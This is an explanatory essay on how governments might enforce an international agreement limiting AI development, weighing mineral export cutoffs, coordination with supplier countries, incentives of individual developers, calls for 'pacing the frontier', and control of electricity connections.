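A cut in mineral supplies meant for AI developers would hurt other people first. China's 2025 restrictions temporarily closed car plants in the United States and Europe, as The Northern Miner's *Trump leaves Beijing with no rare earth deal confirmed* recounts, but the supply of AI chips kept growing because AI buyers can outbid almost everyone. To affect AI developers, a government would have to cut supplies so deeply that hospitals, carmakers and power companies suffered too. It might then hesitate to carry out the threat, and a rival that expected this would take the threat less seriously.

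A country cut off from a supply can also get it through others, as happened with the gallium ban. To prevent this, the state imposing the penalty has to restrict exports to every country, as China did with heavy rare earths, or persuade other suppliers to join in. Countries with no part in the AI agreement would want something in return for their losses. A treaty that specified the penalty in advance and included the main suppliers would reduce this problem. It would also give Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies make most of the tools, chips and memory, a say in its terms.

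A threat against a whole country may also fail to deter individual companies. Suppose five American developers have agreed to a limit, and China will cut off minerals if any of them breaks it. The cutoff would cost each company 4, but a company that broke the limit alone would gain 10. It would come out 6 ahead, while its four rivals would each lose 4 despite keeping to the limit. A foreign threat therefore works only if it leads the American government to police its own companies.

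Some of those companies have asked for rules. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging Washington to back an international effort to develop tools for such pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Critics warned that government intervention could mostly protect the profits of the leading companies.

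Control of electricity could be the most practical way for a country to enforce an AI agreement at home, though it is almost useless against a foreign rival. Utilities already know how much power each large site draws, and regulators already decide who may connect. Disconnecting a site stops its chips at once without disrupting other industries, such as carmaking. Inspectors from the other country could check the same meters. But no government is willing to use the grid for this purpose.
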